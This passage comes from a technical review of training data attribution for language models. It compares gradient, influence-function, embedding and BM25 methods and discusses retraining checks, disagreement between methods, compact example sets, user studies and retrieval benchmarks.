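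Berdoz and colleagues checked the measure by removing the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for each of four Gutenberg texts and retraining the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's top passages raised the loss on the generated text more than removing those from BM25, TrackStar or the embedding search. This is the right kind of check, but it covered only four texts, and they didn't retrain the Wikipedia model, where BM25 had come first at *k* = 1.

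### Sensitivity now and contribution then

In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues distinguish an example's contribution to a model from the model's sensitivity to that example. Contribution can be measured by retraining without the example. Someone who has only the finished model can at best measure sensitivity, for instance by taking a further training step.

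Their standard for sensitivity is to train the finished model further, once on all the data and once on everything except the example *z*. Write θ⁺ and θ⁺<sub>−z</sub> for the resulting parameters. The sensitivity of a query *q* to *z* is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(q,\theta^{+}_{-z})-L(q,\theta^{+})\big]$$

where the average is over random orders of the training data. The second term is necessary because most neural networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes them whether or not *z* is present.

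Wei and colleagues compared this standard with eight gradient-based methods on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one dataset of film-review sentences. On the tabular data, the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine often matched the standard well after a little further training, but less well as training continued. The match for influence functions declined less with longer training, but was never as close as the best match from those two methods. All the methods matched the standard much less well on the images and the sentences, which makes it hard to rely on any of them for language models. The text model was BERT, which is very small by current standards.

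The dot product generally did better than the cosine here, whereas the cosine did better on C4. One likely reason is that Wei and colleagues scored only 50 or 100 randomly chosen training examples. A search through 365 million passages finds the few with extreme gradients, but a small random sample usually contains none of them.

Even with this standard, the ranking of the methods changes with the amount of further training, and the definition doesn't specify the right amount. Applying the standard also takes a lot of computation. For the text model, 50 examples and 100 random orders required about 5,000 further training runs, though Wei and colleagues found that 10 or 20 orders gave most of the benefit.

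Sensitivity and contribution differ most for examples that a model has learned well. Another training step on such an example would change almost nothing, but retraining without the example might remove what the model learned from it.

The negative log-odds, which Yu and colleagues used to improve retrieval, might therefore reflect contribution even though it is a poor guide to sensitivity. To test this on FTRACE, they removed the training documents each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. The table gives the fall after the largest removal, averaged over eight retraining runs.

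| Method | Fall with the usual scores | Fall with the best repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| Gradient dot product | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

TRAK improved the most, by a factor of 4.9 before rounding. The new loss helped all three methods at every removal size, so it seems to recover some information about what the model learned from, even where the documents would have little effect now. Keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens had helped a great deal with the invented functions, but here it changed the result by at most six points in either direction. A choice that improves retrieval on one benchmark may therefore do little for influence on another.

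Removing many documents at once avoids the problem of near-duplicates, but a large fall then shows only that the removed documents mattered together, not that the top-ranked one mattered more than the hundredth. An explanation of a single output usually consists of just a few examples, so this result supports the explanation less than it first appears to.

### Two methods can pass and still disagree

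Even where the source really is the most influential example, finding it says little about the rest of the ranking. Suppose that two methods rank the same five candidates:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source | Source |
| 2 | Example 1 | Example 4 |
| 3 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
| 4 | Example 3 | Example 2 |
| 5 | Example 4 | Example 1 |

Both methods pass the retrieval test, but their rankings differ on every pair of candidates that doesn't include the source. If the same were true of all 988 LIMA examples, the rankings would match on 987 of 487,578 pairs, or about 0.2%. The two lists of the three most influential examples would have only the source in common.

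The untested pairs matter because most real queries have no source in the training data, so an explanation of an ordinary output depends entirely on how a method ranks examples that are only related to it. Two methods with an accuracy of 0.99 on paraphrased queries could give unrelated explanations of the same ordinary output.

Schoenegger and Roth measured how much real methods disagree. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and a fact-tracing set. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they compared the scores that twelve methods gave to 1,000 randomly chosen training documents. The scores from gradient methods had almost no rank correlation with those from embedding methods. The pattern was much the same across models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

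They also inspected 60 pairs of neighbour lists by hand. BM25 often grouped examples that shared a prompt template, such as the repeated instruction to adopt a persona. Gradient-based methods, embedding methods and one method based on internal states tended to group examples by the behaviour they teach. Some of their lists mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, which share neither topic nor wording. Either grouping could be useful, depending on whether someone wants to find a text or understand the model's behaviour.

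Schoenegger and Roth also measure how well methods agree on pairs of documents. For each query, they take random pairs and fit a small model that uses the difference between method A's scores to predict which document method B ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods of the same family. Across families, it exceeded 0.65 only between word-overlap and embedding methods.

In some cases, notably between plain gradients and influence functions, this accuracy was high although the rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents while disagreeing on the full ranking. The definitions suggest a different explanation. Kendall's τ, one of their rank correlations, is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. If they agree on a share *A* of the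 pairs, then

$$\tau = A-(1-A)=2A-1$$

For a single query, 80% agreement on pairs thus means a τ of 0.6, which is not negligible. But the fitted model has one adjustable weight per query, which can be negative. The model can therefore predict a reversed ranking as well as an identical one, so its accuracy is roughly (1 + |τ|)/2. If τ is 0.6 on half of the queries and −0.6 on the other half, the average correlation is zero, but the average accuracy is still 0.8.

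High accuracy with a low average correlation therefore probably means that one method's ranking reverses from query to query. Someone who substituted the method that needs less compute would get the most influential examples for some queries and the least influential for others, without knowing which. Checking the signs of the fitted weights would show whether this happens.

The study provides limited evidence about explanations. Most documents in a random sample of 1,000 have little to do with a given query, so two methods could rank those differently while agreeing on the few that matter. Low agreement also doesn't show which method is right, and Schoenegger and Roth don't try to determine this.

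### Choosing a handful of examples for a reader

A person can read perhaps five or ten examples, so an explanation also depends on how someone chooses them from the ranking. The ten highest-ranked examples may all repeat one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a score for the chosen set as a whole. It measures how closely a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients *a<sub>i</sub>* can reproduce the query's gradient *g*:

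$$10\log_{10}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g-\sum_i t_i a_i\rVert^2}\qquad t_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i t_i=1$$

The unit is the decibel, and higher is better. A set scores 0 if it does no better than a vector of zeros. They tested models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with about 86,600 candidate examples and 1,000 queries. With ten examples per query, the results were:

| How the ten examples were chosen | Score (dB) |
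|---|---|
| Highest influence, by an approximate influence function | −22.87 |
| Highest influence, by LESS | −22.28 |
| At random | −2.57 |
| Lowest influence, by either method | −0.14 |
| Most similar by BM25 | +22.24 |

Taken at face value, the scores mean that the most influential examples explain an output far worse than random ones, and the least influential explain it better than both. Much of this comes from the formula, which requires the weights to add up to 1, so they can't shrink a gradient that is too long. For example, if the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the only chosen example has the gradient (20, 0), the two point in the same direction, but the error is 19 and the score is −25.6. An irrelevant example with a gradient of zero would score higher, at 0.

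A score of −22.87 means that the error is typically about 14 times as long as the query's gradient. An average can't be longer than its longest member, so the chosen sets must include examples with very long gradients. The result is further evidence that such examples take up many of the top places in unnormalised rankings, but only weak evidence that they are irrelevant, because the score doesn't distinguish a long gradient in the right direction from one in the wrong direction.

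BM25 scores remarkably well, leaving an error only about 8% as long as the query's gradient. Ten examples that were merely similar to the query would probably not reproduce its gradient so closely, so the training data may contain near-copies of some queries.

Schoenegger and Roth compared each set's score with how much a training step on the chosen examples raised the probability of the original output. The two were almost uncorrelated over all the sets (0.09), but the correlation was 0.58 among sets that scored above 0. They describe relevance in this sense as necessary for a faithful explanation and say that showing that the examples are useful would require a user study.

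### Evidence from people and from training runs

Studies with users exist, but they mostly compare examples with highlighted features, not one set of examples with another.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people made decisions with advice from an AI. Explanations that highlighted input features led people to rely on the AI too much, which made them less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations by example helped people follow the AI when it was right, without making them less accurate when it was wrong.

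*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found that examples helped people rely on correct advice more appropriately than highlighted features did. But it disagrees about the risk. Compared with people who saw only the AI's suggestion, those who saw examples were worse at trusting their own judgement when they should have. The paper concludes that good examples can be deceptive.

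That is a particular worry for attribution, where a closely matching training example might make a wrong answer seem credible. A reader who saw the LIMA source beside the model's answer about brain cells could mistake the shared topic for support, although the source contradicts the answer. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data. They warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it.

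Researchers have begun to study the users of attribution methods, for instance through the survey in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024). But none of these studies shows that people do better with examples from a method with a higher retrieval score, or even that examples chosen by influence help more than examples chosen by similarity. An experiment could show participants a model's wrong answer with three examples from one of two methods, then ask them which change to the training data would correct the answer. Retraining the model with the changes they chose would test whether they were right.

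Developers can also judge an attribution by what happens when they act on it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

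Scoring single tokens worked much better. Many high-scoring documents were harmless apart from a few words, or scored highly only because of common function words. Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The attribution scores contained useful information, but a list of top-ranked documents, the usual form of an instance-based explanation, was a poor way to use it. Matlin and colleagues add that the experiment does not show whether a classifier of toxic tokens that needs little compute would have done as well.

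They also distinguish an example's past contribution from its future value. A model may have nothing more to learn from an example it has already learned from, so even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't show what to train on next. They propose turning an attribution result into a general rule for selecting data, then comparing that rule on new data with selection methods that need less compute, counting the compute used for attribution. They present no new experiments, and say their position fails if such rules don't outperform those methods.

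### The case for retrieval tests

Every check on influence described above either takes a lot of computation or depends on debatable choices. A retrieval test needs no training runs, so it has no noise from random training orders, and anyone with the same texts and model can repeat it. Hinterleitner and colleagues compared more than a hundred parts of the gradient in a few hours, which nobody could do by retraining.

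Retrieval tests can also expose serious failures if the candidate set is large enough. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK with 300 distractors per query, as earlier work had, its MRR was 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, its MRR fell to 0.001. Its tail-patch score in the full setting was slightly negative, so in this case TRAK failed to find influential texts as well.

The two measures in that experiment agree well when the methods compared belong to the same family. Chang and colleagues tested seven gradient-based variants on the Wikipedia sentences, and the rank correlation between their MRR and tail-patch scores is 0.89. Adding BM25 and the embedding search lowers it to 0.23. Even among the gradient-based variants, the measures agree mostly on large differences. Three variants with an MRR between 0.290 and 0.300 have tail-patch scores from +0.71% to +0.87%, and of these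 three, the one with the highest MRR has the lowest tail-patch score.

This gives some support to how Hinterleitner and colleagues use their benchmark, since they compare parts and projections of one gradient. It suggests that a component with clearly lower retrieval accuracy probably loses information about influence too. It gives no reason to draw conclusions from very small differences, or to prefer BM25 to a gradient method because BM25 finds more sources. The evidence also comes from only seven related variants on one task, which was finding facts, not paraphrases.

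Checking directly how often the source is the candidate that most lowers the query's loss would take little compute on the LIMA benchmark. An experimenter could take one training step on each of the 988 examples, starting each time from the finished model, and compute the loss on every query that has that example as a candidate. This would take 988 training steps and 4,940 loss computations for each kind of query, plus one loss computation per query for the unchanged model. Repeating the check with a few step sizes would show how much the result depends on step size.

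For paraphrased queries, the source would probably rank first nearly always. For model-generated queries, nobody knows how often it would. If it ranked first only about a fifth of the time, the full gradient's accuracy of 0.218 would not count against it as a predictor of the effect of further training. But if the source usually ranked first, gradient cosine would be missing something that shows up after a single training step.
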